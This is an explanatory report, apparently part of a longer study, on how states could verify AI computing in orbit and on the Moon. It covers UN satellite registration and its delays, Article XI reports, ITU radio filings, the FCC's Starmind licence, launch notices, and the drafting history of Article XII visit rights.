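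SpaceX's Starmind would put far more strain on the system. At the 2025 pace, registering its million satellites one by one would take about 380 years. Registration could go faster than that, because adding rows to a table takes little work, a single American filing can cover hundreds of satellites, and UNOOSA is developing an online portal. Some of the officials UNOOSA interviewed for the 2023 study asked whether to register large constellations satellite by satellite or one launch at a time. Registering whole launches would be faster, but an entry for a batch would not show whether any satellite in it differed from the others.

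### How long registration takes

The American filing for May and June 2025 is a good way to measure the delay, because nearly everything in it is an ordinary Starlink satellite with no secret to protect. For a satellite launched on 2 May, the United Nations document gives these dates:

| Step | Date | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2 May 2025 | 0 |
| The United States writes to the UN | 29 September 2025 | 150 |
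| The data enter the Register | 3 October 2025 | 154 |
| Date on the published document | 23 December 2025 | 235 |

The United States took almost five months to send the data, and the UN took four days to enter them. Publication took much longer, and UNOOSA still listed the filing as in process on 23 February 2026, almost ten months after the launch. The UN processed an earlier American list faster. The United States sent it on 25 April 2025, and the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration* (2025), document ST/SG/SER.E/1270, is dated 18 June, less than two months later.

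Developers can train an AI model in weeks or months, so a satellite could finish a training run within five months, before its government had told the UN that it existed.

The delay was much longer, almost three years, for the three military objects in the filing, USA 546, 547 and 548. The filing lists them under a heading for objects "identified after the last report", along with a weather satellite launched in April 2025. It isn't clear why they were registered so late. They may have separated from another spacecraft some time after the launch, or the United States may have preferred to wait. Anyone relying on the Register would not have known about them until late 2025.

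Registration used to be slower. When Jakhu and colleagues wrote, the usual delay was one to two years, and governments had registered about 140 satellites at least ten years after launch. Many of those registrations came after 2003, when the UN and its members began pressing for better compliance. In 2014, for example, Luxembourg registered 16 satellites at once, the oldest of which had been in orbit since 1988.

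ESA names retroactive registration and shorter registration delays as positive trends. American filings support the point about delays. The latest one available to Jakhu and colleagues arrived seven months after the last launch it covered, while the September 2025 filing arrived three months after.

Some of the improvement in the newest figures may not be real, though, because ESA groups delays by year of launch. By May 2026, a satellite launched in 2025 could have waited at most about 16 months, so any that end up taking three years to register aren't in the data yet. Retroactive registration is also much less useful for verification than for history, since a satellite registered 26 years late may have stopped working long before.

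### What governments say about it

With British funding, UNOOSA sent questionnaires to governments and interviewed more than 75 officials and experts for its 2023 study. Forty-six states and ESA took part, including the United States, Britain, France, India and Japan, but not China or Russia. The answers are anonymous, which probably made them franker but also means that nobody can tell which country gave which reason for not complying.

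Some officials said they had no duty to register a particular satellite because their country wasn't a party to the Convention, because students had built the satellite for education or demonstration, or because it had already fallen back to Earth. Only the first reason is strong. The Convention has no exemption for educational or experimental satellites, and the duty begins when a satellite reaches orbit, so it doesn't end when the satellite comes down. Officials could easily make the demonstration argument again for computing satellites, since the first AI satellites are largely demonstrations.

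Other governments accepted that satellites had gone unregistered and gave reasons. Some had expected another state to register them, and some were still waiting for the operator to send the details. Others said they couldn't register the satellite because they weren't a launching State, and had informed the UN by another route.

The treaty's wording adds to the confusion. The Spanish text defines a launching State partly as one that "promotes" a launch, whereas the English text uses "procures", and officials from Spanish-speaking countries pointed out the inconsistency. Many governments use a more practical test and think the State of registry should be the one with authority over whoever has "the hand on the joystick".

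Governments also interpret the deadline of "as soon as practicable" very differently, and in practice it has meant anything from days to years. National rules give operators between two days and three months to report to their own government. Two weeks is practicable, at least for a government that prepares, since one government enters satellites in its national register when it authorises them, before launch, and notifies the UN about two weeks after it receives the final orbit.

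Even a prompt entry may rest only on what the operator reported. One official said that the national body responsible for registration had no power to inspect or verify, and wasn't responsible for whether the operator's information was correct. Another government monitored the news media to keep track of its country's launches. The UN doesn't check the information either, so a false statement could enter the Register unchecked.

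States are worse at reporting the end of a satellite's life. Fewer than a third of the parties in the study said they sent the UN the required notice when an object left Earth orbit, or would do so. Some of the others had not yet had a satellite come down. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a 2007 weapons test and, Jakhu and colleagues note, never told the UN that the satellite was gone. Unreported losses would make estimates of computing capacity based on the Register too high, while missing entries would make them too low.

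Some of the pressure to comply comes from launch providers. Some companies worry about liability, so they want to know which state will register a satellite before they agree to launch it. Some countries with launch sites have registered foreign satellites as a "last resort" so that they would not go unregistered.

### What follows from not registering

A party to the Convention that fails to register a satellite breaks the treaty, and Jakhu and colleagues argue that this is "an internationally wrongful act" for which the state bears responsibility. In practice the breach has very few consequences, because the Convention has no penalties or dispute procedure and gives the UN no authority to question what a state submits or leaves out. Another state could bring a formal complaint, but Jakhu and colleagues think this unlikely. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague adopted optional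 rules for space disputes in 2011, but nobody had used them by the time Jakhu and colleagues wrote. They have more hope that public embarrassment will lead states to comply.

Without a fixed deadline, it would also be hard to prove that a state was in breach. A government that has said nothing for two years can claim it is still gathering the data.

It is less certain whether states outside the Convention must register. Jakhu and colleagues argue that registration under the 1961 resolution has become customary international law, meaning a rule that binds all states because they have consistently followed it in the belief that they must. If so, non-parties would also have to register. But UNOOSA's study describes registration under the resolution as voluntary, and some of the officials interviewed for it plainly thought they had no obligation. This counts against the argument, because a custom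 is binding only if states generally believe it is.

Under the 1972 Liability Convention, launching states are liable for damage caused by a satellite whether or not any state has registered it. Registration does affect who has authority over the satellite, because the state that registers it has jurisdiction and control. If no state has registered a data centre in space, it is less clear whose courts and regulators can give its operator orders about it.

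Registering a satellite does not make its launch lawful. North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December 2012, although UN Security Council resolutions barred it from launches using ballistic missile technology. It notified the UN 41 days later, more than three times as fast as the United States did for its Starlink satellites in May 2025. It described the satellite as surveying crops, forests and natural disasters, and the UN appears to have registered it without further inquiry.

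## Other disclosures: Article XI, radio filings, licences and launch notices

Records of a satellite usually exist long before its government registers it. Its operator needs radio frequencies and normally a licence, and the launching country may warn others of the upcoming launch. Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty also contains a reporting duty that is separate from registration and much broader. These four channels could supply some of what a one-line registration entry leaves out, although nobody designed them with computing in mind.

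### Article XI: reporting activities as well as objects

Under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, states agree to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about the "nature, conduct, locations and results" of their activities in space. The International Institute of Space Law's *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty* (2026) interprets these terms broadly. It takes "nature" to mean the type or purpose of an activity, and "conduct" to mean how it is carried out, including who operates it and which state supervises the operator.

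The Institute also stresses that Article XI is about activities, whereas registration is about objects. When ADA Space uploaded a general-purpose language model to satellites already in orbit, the objects stayed the same, so the Registration Convention didn't require a new report. But the activity had changed, so Article XI arguably did call for one. The same argument would apply if the owner of an orbital data centre rented it to a new customer.

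The duty has a large loophole, because states must inform others only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", and each government decides for itself what that means. The Institute concludes that Article XI is "not strictly a mandatory reporting regime". That may understate the duty, since states "agree to inform" under the treaty. Still, a government could keep quiet about a military or commercial computer and claim that disclosure wasn't practicable, and no body has the authority to overrule it.

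Governments have made just over sixty submissions that refer to Article XI, about one a year since 1967. Some come from states that don't consider themselves the State of registry, and contain much the same information as a registration. Others are safety assessments of nuclear power sources or descriptions of lunar missions. States rarely report military missions, and when they report a mission with both civilian and military uses, they typically describe only the civilian side. Computing satellites would often have both uses, because the same chips can be used to look for failing crops or tanks.

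The Institute attributes the low numbers partly to the lack of a format, a deadline or guidance on how much detail to give. Nobody checks the submissions; the Secretary-General's job under Article XI is to pass the information on.

### The template under negotiation

Since 2024, the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee has been discussing how to make Article XI more useful. In 2023, Luxembourg and Germany proposed a standard template and a searchable database in *Dedicated Tools and Practices for Enhanced Information Sharing*, and suggested modelling the template on UNOOSA's registration form.

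In May 2025, Franziska Knur, who chairs the subcommittee's working group on the space treaties, circulated a first draft of a template, COPUOS's *First Ideas for a Template on Article XI Outer Space Treaty* (2025). It has fields for the operator's name and contact details, the national licence, the radio filing and the mission's timeline. States could submit it while still planning a mission and update it later. For verification, this would be a big improvement on the UN Register, because one page would link a satellite to the company that runs it and to its licence and radio filing.

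However, a state could leave any section blank. The draft also has no category for computing. Its options for an activity's main objective are scientific research, communications, observation, servicing, infrastructure and "other". A state could list an orbital data centre under "infrastructure" or "other", and only a free-text description would distinguish it from a fuel depot. The Institute recommends adding keywords for newer activities, such as debris mitigation and servicing satellites in orbit.

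The working group reached general agreement on a draft template in April 2026 and aims to finalise it at the subcommittee's next session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The group called a searchable database "desirable" but did not decide to build one. The template has probably got this far because it is voluntary. Because the committee works by consensus, a compulsory version with a line for computing capacity would be much harder to agree on.

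The Institute's report is not entirely independent of this work, because Knur advised the twelve experts on the project, as the Institute disclosed in *IISL submits contribution on Article XI OST to UN COPUOS LSC 2026*. One of the report's ideas could mislead readers interested in verification. Companies might submit information directly to a website, which would label it "unverified" and label information from governments "verified". The "verified" label would mean only that a government had sent the information, even if nobody had compared it with the satellite.

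### Radio filings

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies so that satellites don't interfere with each other's signals. Companies must file through their governments, usually years before launch. Each filing lists the frequencies, the orbits and the number of satellites planned. ITU staff check whether it complies with the radio rules, and other governments check whether the new signals would interfere with their own.

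Radio filings give the earliest warning of the four channels, but they are a poor guide to which satellites will be launched. Over the Christmas holidays of 2025, China filed for about 203,000 satellites on behalf of members of a new research and business consortium. Hill, in *No more room in space?*, reports that two proposed constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, have 96,714 satellites each, together 95% of the total. China submitted those two filings a day before the consortium was registered as an organisation. Rwanda had earlier filed for 337,320 satellites, none of which has reached orbit. SpaceX has filed through several countries, including for 29,998 satellites through Tonga.

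Governments file for more than they need because an operator that files later generally has to accommodate those that filed earlier.

The ITU gives an operator seven years from filing to start using its frequencies. A large constellation then has two years to reach 10% of its planned size, five to reach 50% and seven to reach 100%. The first CTC-1 satellite could therefore launch as late as the end of 2032, and the ITU might not find out until the end of 2034 whether even 10% of the constellation, or 9,671 satellites, exists. A verifier who counted filings would vastly overestimate China's computing in orbit, and would still not know which of the planned satellites were for computing, because the same frequencies can carry broadband or the output of an AI model.

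The ITU has a procedure for challenging entries, which the UN Register lacks. If reliable information suggests that a state isn't using its frequencies as recorded, the ITU's radio bureau can ask the state to explain. The state has three months to answer. If it ignores that request and two reminders, the ITU's Radio Regulations Board can cancel the entry. States accept this procedure because their entries are valuable to them, and an agreement on computing would need a similar one. But the ITU's procedure covers only the use of radio frequencies, so the ITU would have no grounds to ask what a satellite was computing.

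Radio filings omit some of the most relevant traffic. ITU rules don't cover lasers, and SpaceX plans to connect its Starmind satellites to each other and to its Starlink network by laser. The FCC's February 2026 notice of the application cites SpaceX's claim of "petabit" capacity for these links (a petabit is a million gigabits). Starmind's radio links are for backup and emergencies, so its radio filings would be a poor basis for estimating the constellation's computing. Member states also keep their freedom over military radio under the ITU's constitution, so a military data centre may have no useful filing.

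### Licences and the Starmind order

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. It requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of them, and most spacefaring states meet this duty through licences. The treaty doesn't specify what a state must ask applicants, so licences can differ widely in how much they reveal.

National systems are at different stages. Luxembourg, which has had a general space law since 2020, told the Legal Subcommittee in April 2026 that it had recently agreed with Britain on how to divide responsibility when a satellite is transferred, according to another United Nations transcript from the session. Such agreements could settle who is responsible for a data centre after a sale, which the Registration Convention doesn't. At the same meeting, Singapore said it had set up a space agency two weeks earlier,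 which would develop national space legislation.

The most important licence for computing so far is the FCC's Starmind order of 25 November 2026. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) notes that the order is 14 pages long, which is short for a system of up to a million satellites. SpaceX applied on 30 January, and the public could read the application and comment on it. *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon's satellite subsidiary Kuiper, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all opposed it. Rivals are useful checkers because they have the expertise and motive to find mistakes, but they look for the mistakes that could hurt them. These objections were about radio interference, collisions, debris and astronomy.

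The order is fairly exact about orbits. The satellites may use six altitude bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). Two are below 600 kilometres, and the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for disposing of satellites there. The other four start at 686 kilometres or higher, and SpaceX must submit a final debris plan before it uses them. SpaceX had asked for orbits up to 2,000 kilometres, about twice as high as the FCC approved, so the order is a better guide than the application to where the satellites may orbit.

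SpaceX must have one satellite working in its assigned orbit by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full constellation by 2040. Twice a year it must also report how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered the atmosphere and how often its operators acted to avoid a close approach.

These reports could be quite valuable to a verifier because they would provide a regular count from a named company that could lose its licence. They would also cover satellites that had come down, which governments are supposed to report to the UN but often don't. The count could still go out of date quickly, since SpaceX would have to add an average of 25,000 satellites between reports to get from one to 100,000 in two years.

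A count of satellites also doesn't measure computing. None of the conditions described by GeekRadar, EconoTimes or CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* concerns the number or type of chips, the customers or the models they run. SpaceX could presumably replace its first satellites with ones with ten times the computing capacity, and the reports would show the same number in orbit.

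The FCC has little reason to ask about chips, because it licenses these satellites as radio stations. Its standard technical form for satellites, Schedule S, covers details such as radio beams and orbital planes. SpaceX asked the FCC to waive parts of that form, according to Finviz's *FCC invites Elon Musk's SpaceX to comment on orbital datacenter plan*. Where the FCC did consider computing, it treated it as a benefit, and its order cites American leadership in AI as a reason for approval.

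The FCC (2026) overhauled its satellite licensing in July 2026, announcing that it was removing many rules it considered unnecessary and requiring operators to share tracking data. Outsiders should therefore learn more about where American satellites are, but not about what is in them.

China has required licences for civil launches since 2002, but it has no public equivalent of the FCC's docket, where anyone can read an application, the objections and the decision. Outsiders can't tell from the public record what Chinese regulators asked Zhejiang Lab or ADA Space about their computers, or what conditions the regulators set.

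Even so, more is public about the computing capacity of China's satellites than about Starmind's licensed capacity. Hangzhou's city government published a combined figure for the first 12 Three-Body satellites, and ADA Space has described how many of its planned satellites will train models and how many will run them. Both organisations want to impress investors and officials, so their announcements are more likely to exaggerate than to understate. The announcements would also stop if publicity became inconvenient, for instance because an agreement had set a limit.

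### Launch notices

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation of 2002 is a set of political commitments on missiles and space rockets, not a treaty. More than 140 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and India. They promise to notify one another before launching a ballistic missile or a space rocket, because the two can look alike on an early-warning screen.

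A launch notice gives the general class of rocket, the period in which it may launch, the launch area and the planned direction. It doesn't have to describe the payload, so a rocket carrying 27 broadband satellites and one carrying 27 data centres could have identical notices. The notices go to the other members through a contact point in Austria, not to the public. Nobody formally checks them, but a country with early-warning satellites would see the launch itself and could fairly easily spot a missing notice.

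The notices mainly help a verifier know when to watch. Sensors can pick up new satellites more easily in the first hours, before they spread out and change orbit. Members also report each year how many space rockets they launched, and the Code encourages them to invite observers to their launch sites. Observers could in principle visit before a satellite is enclosed in its rocket, but such visits are voluntary, and the host decides what the visitors see.

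China hasn't joined the Code, so it had no duty under it to announce the rocket that carried ADA Space's eight computing satellites in October 2026. It has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a separate agreement since 2009. It also publicly warns aircraft and ships to avoid areas where rocket stages may fall, which gives other countries some notice of its launches.

### What each channel would tell a verifier

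| Channel | Existence | Capacity | Control | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article XI | If the state chooses to report | Only if volunteered | Operator and supervising state, if reported | In general terms, if reported |
| ITU filings | Plans, many of them never built | No | The state that filed, and sometimes the operator | Type of radio service only |
| Starmind licence | Approved maximum, then counts twice a year | No | The licensed company | "Data centre", but not what it runs |
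| Hague Code notices | A rocket, but not what it carries | No | The launching country | No |

Licensing provides the most reliable information about whether a facility exists and who controls it, because a regulator can refuse or withdraw permission if a company doesn't provide that information. Licensing also varies more between countries than the other three kinds of disclosure. None of the four requires anyone to state a facility's computing capacity, and none would identify a customer who rented the chips for a month.

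## The right to visit installations on the Moon

Registrations, radio filings and licences all depend on what a government or company reports, but Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets states visit and look for themselves. It opens all "stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of the other parties, "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give "reasonable advance notice" so that the two sides can hold "appropriate consultations" and take precautions to keep people safe and avoid disrupting the facility's normal work.

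The article granting this right is two sentences long in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States in the Exploration*. It applies only on celestial bodies, so it doesn't cover satellites. For a computer on the Moon, it is the strongest right other states have. Its exact strength is hard to judge because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about visits for months, then settled on wording that each could interpret in its own way.

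### The argument of 1966

The United States first asked for much more. Its draft of June 1966, reproduced in the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966), would have opened every area of a celestial body, and everything built there, "at all times" to other states active on celestial bodies. According to Dembling and Arons's *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967), the model was the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Both were NASA lawyers, so they give an American account, but the UN records support most of it.

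The Soviet draft had no equivalent article. It provided for free access to all regions of celestial bodies, which would have let a state land next to another state's base but not enter it. In July the Soviet delegation accepted the American article on three conditions, which it described as drafting changes: the reference to areas had to be removed, "at all times" had to be deleted, and visits had to be reciprocal and at a time both sides had agreed.

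The United States gave up the reference to areas but lost little by doing so, because Article I of the final treaty guarantees free access to all areas. It resisted the other two. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, argued that they would frustrate the right of access and that the same rule had caused no difficulties in Antarctica.

The two sides restated their positions on 3 August, and the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventieth Meeting* (1966) contains both speeches. Morozov, the Soviet delegate, would not accept any right to visit unless the treaty specified how states would exercise it, and he wanted them to agree on dates in advance. Goldberg answered that requiring prior agreement implied "a sort of veto". The record is a summary that the UN translated from French, so those may not be his exact words, but his objection is clear. Morozov also had a point when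 he replied that he accepted free access in principle but that the Americans had no practical method for applying it to spacecraft.

Other delegations proposed compromises, which the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966) reproduces. Italy suggested "free immediate access", provided the timing of a visit didn't endanger the crew or the installation's operation. Japan kept "at all times" but would have required visitors to take the greatest care not to interfere. Britain's delegate warned on 4 August that insisting on agreement before every visit "might frustrate the entire principle of open access", according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966). Mongolia, supporting the Soviet Union, argued that a state keeps jurisdiction over what it launches, and that agreeing on the time of a visit was consistent with this.

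In September the United States dropped "at all times" and proposed the sentence on notice, consultations and precautions that is now in the treaty. Dembling and Arons write that the delegations agreed on this text rapidly, which seems slightly overstated. In the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-Third Meeting* (1966), from 16 September, Goldberg complains that the Soviet delegation seemed unwilling even to discuss it. The Soviet Union was holding out for a separate article on tracking stations, requiring any country that let the Americans track spacecraft from its territory to let the Soviets do the same. Private talks settled both matters that autumn, and the two governments announced agreement on the treaty in December.

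The Soviet Union wanted both states to have to agree on the time of a visit, and the United States wanted access at all times. The treaty includes neither requirement. It also omits a US proposal to let any party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, so if two governments read Article XII differently, neither can use the treaty to make the other accept a ruling.

### What a visitor may see

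Article XII requires a broad range of things on the Moon to be open to foreign visitors. A server there is "equipment", whether it has its own building or sits inside someone else's lander. This is an advantage over registration, where a computer on another organisation's spacecraft may never get its own entry. But the right to visit covers only what is on the Moon, and the operator's control room, customer contracts and billing records would nearly all be on Earth.

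It is less clear what "open" means. It could allow visitors only to look around, or it could allow them to examine everything in detail. The Antarctic Treaty makes stations open "to inspection", which suggests detailed examination. Article XII does not mention inspection. The first American draft didn't either, so the omission can't be attributed to the Soviet delegation.

Goldberg nevertheless described the purpose as inspection. On 3 August he told the other delegations that free access would guarantee that no equipment on the Moon served non-peaceful purposes. A visitor can hardly confirm this from the entrance, so his argument supports a right to look closely enough to judge what a piece of equipment is for. That may take a few minutes for a rocket or a gun, but it may be impossible for a computer, because the same chips can do so many jobs.

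Even on Goldberg's reading, visitors would be checking only whether the activity was peaceful. Article IV of the treaty bans weapons tests, military bases and military manoeuvres on celestial bodies. It doesn't restrict computing, so training a commercial AI model on the Moon would not breach it. Visitors who found a large data centre would have no rule to judge it against unless states had agreed on one separately.

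The early American, Soviet and Japanese proposals all limited visits to states that were active on celestial bodies. The final article gives the right to any party, so Luxembourg has the same right as China. But the treaty doesn't define "representatives". Government officials clearly qualify, and a state could presumably appoint a company's astronaut or another country's. It is less clear whether a robot qualifies. One can argue that a rover is only the tool officials in a control room use to carry out their visit, or that the drafters meant people, since they worried about oxygen supplies and astronauts' lives. Under the second reading, almost no state could use the right.

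A state would need to rely on Article XII to send a rover inside a foreign station. It could already drive the rover up to the station and photograph it from outside, because Article I allows free access to the surrounding ground.

### Whether the host can refuse

"Reciprocity" caused the most confusion in 1966, and the Soviet delegation never defined it adequately. Dembling and Arons record several possible meanings that worried other governments. Australia, Mexico and Britain saw that a state with no interest in visiting others might claim that it didn't have to admit anyone. Italy and Canada raised the case of countries with few or no installations. A state with five stations might exchange one visit with a state that had only one, then keep its other four closed. A country with nothing on the Moon would have no visit to offer in return.

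Goldberg read reciprocity more narrowly. In his view, a state had to admit visitors even if it had never asked to visit another state's installations, but it could refuse visitors from a state that had denied it access. He told the other delegations that the United States would accept the word "reciprocity" if they all shared this interpretation and the rest of the article was consistent with it.

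It is unclear whether other states shared this interpretation. Before the US Senate decided whether to approve the treaty, its Committee on Foreign Relations held hearings on 7 and 13 March and 12 April 1967, published as *Treaty on Outer Space* (1967). Goldberg, the American ambassador, testified that American agreement to reciprocity rested on his interpretation. Dembling and Arons, both government lawyers, cautiously call this an understanding "apparently reached". The last stage of the negotiation was private, and Goldberg's statement to American senators doesn't bind Russia or China.

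He took the same position on consultations. The United States had accepted the sentence on advance notice on the basis that it gave the host no right to veto a visit. On this point the drafting history supports him, because states that reject a term and adopt a weaker one usually intend the weaker meaning. The Soviet Union had asked for the timing of visits to be "subject to agreement", and the final text has "consultations" instead.

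Lawyers have read the treaty's other consultation clause the same way. Article IX lets a state request consultations if it expects another's activity to interfere harmfully with its own. SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study of the law on solar power satellites, concludes that the two sides must consult in good faith but that the objecting state gets no veto. If "consultations" means the same in Article XII, a host can ask to postpone a visit but can't delay it indefinitely.

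However, a host that wants to delay a visit can give reasons instead of simply refusing. The visitor must take "maximum precautions" to avoid interfering with normal operations, and a data centre normally operates around the clock. Opening a cabinet might let in lunar dust, which is abrasive and clings to surfaces. Shutting down a server for an inspection could ruin a customer's computing job. A host could sincerely object to every proposed date, and an outsider would struggle to tell this from obstruction.

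A visit to a lunar installation could be fairly good evidence of what hardware exists there, but very poor evidence of what that hardware was running a week earlier. Reaching the Moon takes about three days, and preparing a mission takes months or years, so the host would know about a visit long before any formal notice. In that time the host could easily delete a model and load something harmless, but could hardly dismantle a large installation without anyone noticing.

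Goldberg also told the senators why the weaker text was tolerable. Life on the Moon would be hazardous, and the United States didn't want a Soviet visit to put American astronauts at risk. He added that for the foreseeable future it would be immensely difficult to do anything forbidden there without detection. That was a sensible assumption for missile bases, which need many launches and a lot of construction. It is less sensible for computing, because the forbidden activity could be a software change.

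### Antarctica, and a second Moon treaty

The Antarctic Treaty, from which the Americans took their draft, contains a fuller right to visit. So does the Moon Agreement of 1979, which was meant to strengthen Article XII.

| | Outer Space Treaty, Article XII | Antarctic Treaty, Article VII | Moon Agreement, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may visit | Representatives of any party | Observers named by states with a vote in treaty meetings | Any party, alone, with another's help or through the UN |
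| When | After reasonable advance notice | At any time | After reasonable advance notice |
| Reciprocity | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Stated purpose | None | Ensuring that parties observe the treaty | Checking that activities comply with the agreement |
| Known use | None | About sixty inspection missions | None |

The Antarctic inspections began in 1963, when New Zealand inspected American stations. The United States followed in early 1964, little more than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and its observers visited Soviet stations among others. Goldberg therefore had a precedent when he said that the rule worked. States have since carried out about sixty inspection missions, most of them covering several stations. Inspectors have not reported a military base or a weapons test. Since the 1990s, when an environmental protocol gave them more to check, they have mostly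 written about fuel tanks, waste, sewage and old rubbish.

The Antarctic inspections show that rival states can let each other's officials walk through their buildings for decades without a crisis, but this doesn't prove that the inspections kept the peace. No government had much reason to build missile silos in Antarctica, so the system has never had to catch a determined cheat. The visits also tend to be short and to take place in the southern summer, when ships and aircraft can get there.

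Inspectors have had more trouble with equipment that has both civilian and military uses. Several countries run satellite ground stations in Antarctica, and critics have asked whether armed forces use the data. An inspector can count the antennas and ask the staff what they are used for, but an antenna looks the same whether its data goes to a weather office or a navy. This problem would be worse with computers.

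Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty opened stations and equipment to observers, but the parties still thought it necessary to add, in the 1991 environmental protocol, that observers may see the records the protocol requires stations to keep. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty is weaker and has no such rule on records, so it is hard to argue that it gives visitors a right to copy a computer's logs. Antarctic observers also stay under their own country's jurisdiction while they work, a protection the Outer Space Treaty does not give a visitor inside another state's module.

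The Moon Agreement drops reciprocity and states the purpose of visits. Each party may "assure itself" that the others' activities on the Moon are compatible with the agreement, according to the text reproduced in *Moon Agreement* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security group. This makes it harder for a host to limit visitors to a guided tour, because they need to learn enough to judge compliance. A state may act with another state's help or through UN procedures, which would matter a great deal to countries without rockets. The agreement also counts orbits around the Moon as part of the Moon.

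Some American critics disliked these features. A 1980 study of solar power satellites, in the collection of the Space Studies Institute (SSI), an American research organisation, reports their complaint, which was correct, that the agreement would widen foreign governments' right to inspect American facilities. The study also points to the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. This protection is a practical obstacle as well as a tradition, because the private company that owns the computer might go to court if its government ordered it to admit Chinese officials. A government that wanted to honour Article XII would do well to write the duty to admit visitors into the company's licence from the start.

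The Moon Agreement has fewer than twenty parties, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Saudi Arabia withdrew at the start of 2024. The main dispute was over mining, because the agreement describes the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, so the small number of parties doesn't prove that states objected to the inspection clause. But none of the states likely to build a large computer on the Moon has accepted the clause.

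### Nobody has used Article XII

No state appears ever to have asked for a visit under Article XII, and there has been little opportunity for one. Only twelve people have walked on the Moon, all Americans between 1969 and 1972, and none went near a Soviet spacecraft.

Apollo astronauts visited one earlier installation, the American probe Surveyor 3. In November 1969 the crew of Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from the probe, which had been on the Moon for two and a half years. They photographed it, cut off its camera and some other parts, and brought these home for engineers to examine in a laboratory. The visit shows how much people on site can learn when the owner consents. Had Surveyor been Soviet, the crew could lawfully have photographed it but not cut parts off, since Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty leaves ownership and jurisdiction with the state that launched the object.

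Dust thrown up by the arriving lander had sandblasted the old probe, and hosts might worry about similar damage. They could cite this visit as evidence when asking visitors to land well away from their radiators and solar panels.

No state has yet visited another's installation on the Moon, so every disputed phrase remains unsettled. In Antarctica, sixty years of visits have established how much warning inspectors give, how long they stay and what questions the staff will answer. The first host and visitor on the Moon would have to work these things out themselves, probably while their governments were already suspicious of each other.

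### A computer that reached the Moon

A small data store has already reached the Moon. Lonestar, a company in Florida, built a payload about the size of a hardback book, with eight terabytes of storage and a modest processor, and sold space on it as a backup that would be safe from floods and wars on Earth. Its customers included the state of Florida and the government of the Isle of Man. The payload flew on Athena, a lander that the Texan company Intuitive Machines built for its IM-2 mission, and Lonestar reported successful tests on the way. On 6 March 2025 Athena came down near the Moon's south pole, tipped onto its side in a crater, and ran out of power within about a day.

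Suppose China wanted to check what Lonestar's device was. The device and the lander each count as "equipment" or a "space vehicle" on a celestial body, so Article XII plainly covers them. The United States is responsible for the companies involved and would receive the notice. It would struggle to claim that a visit would interfere with normal operations, because there are none. On Goldberg's reading, reciprocity would not be an obstacle either if China had never refused an American visit.

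The visitors could then look at a defunct lander lying in a crater. To learn anything about the computer, they would have to open a compartment, take out the storage and read it, which Article XII does not allow. The device belongs to Lonestar, the United States has jurisdiction, and the files belong to customers, some of them governments. The phrase "open to representatives" is a weak basis for copying another state's archives. A copy would also be useless to the visitors if the customers had encrypted their files.

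A working data centre would offer a visitor more, depending on what the host allowed:

- **Looking from outside** needs little or no permission. It would show the size of the installation, its solar panels or reactor, and its radiators.
- **Taking measurements without touching** is a grey area. Article XII neither allows nor forbids a thermal camera, and a visitor could argue that a passive sensor interferes with nothing.
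- **Opening cabinets and counting chips** would need the host's consent, since it affects both safety and operations.
- **Copying logs or testing software** goes beyond any reading of the article that a government has put forward.

The thermal camera would let visitors roughly estimate how much computing an installation could be doing. A computer turns practically all its electricity into heat, which on the Moon, as in orbit, leaves mostly through radiators. One face of a radiator at 300 kelvin sheds about 413 watts per square metre, by the same formula that applies to satellites. If visitors measured ten square metres at that temperature, the installation would be shedding about 4.1 kilowatts, enough for perhaps five H100 chips. Sunlight, dust and heat from other equipment would make the estimate less accurate, but visitors could still distinguish five chips from five thousand without touching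 the machine.

The estimate would apply only to the day of the visit. A host could turn off half the chips before the visitors arrived, so the size of the radiators is a better guide to capacity than their temperature.

### Who could afford to go

In 2022 NASA's inspector general estimated that one launch of the agency's Moon rocket and crew capsule would cost $4.1 billion, excluding the lander. No government is likely to spend that much to inspect a computer. Sending a robot costs far less. NASA paid Intuitive Machines roughly $60 million to carry its instruments on the IM-2 lander. Other customers also paid for space on board, and the lander fell over. Only the Soviet Union, the United States, China, India and Japan have made soft landings on the Moon.

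Most of the treaty's parties can't use the right to visit unless a rover counts as a "representative" or someone else visits for them. Unlike the Moon Agreement, Article XII doesn't mention help from other states, but it doesn't forbid it. A state could appoint an astronaut already living at a nearby base as its representative. The astronaut could drive to the installation in a few hours, and the state wouldn't need to land anyone on the Moon.

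Visits could become realistic if two bases end up near each other, as present plans suggest. The United States and China are both aiming for the south pole, where some ridges get sunlight for most of the year and nearby craters hold ice. NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Under the schedule it set out earlier that year, its next mission will test docking with landers in Earth orbit in 2027, and a crew will land on the Moon in 2028. NASA also put its planned lunar-orbit station on hold to concentrate on a surface base. China intends to land astronauts by 2030. It also leads the International Lunar Research Station with Russia, and a basic version of the station is planned to be working by 2035.

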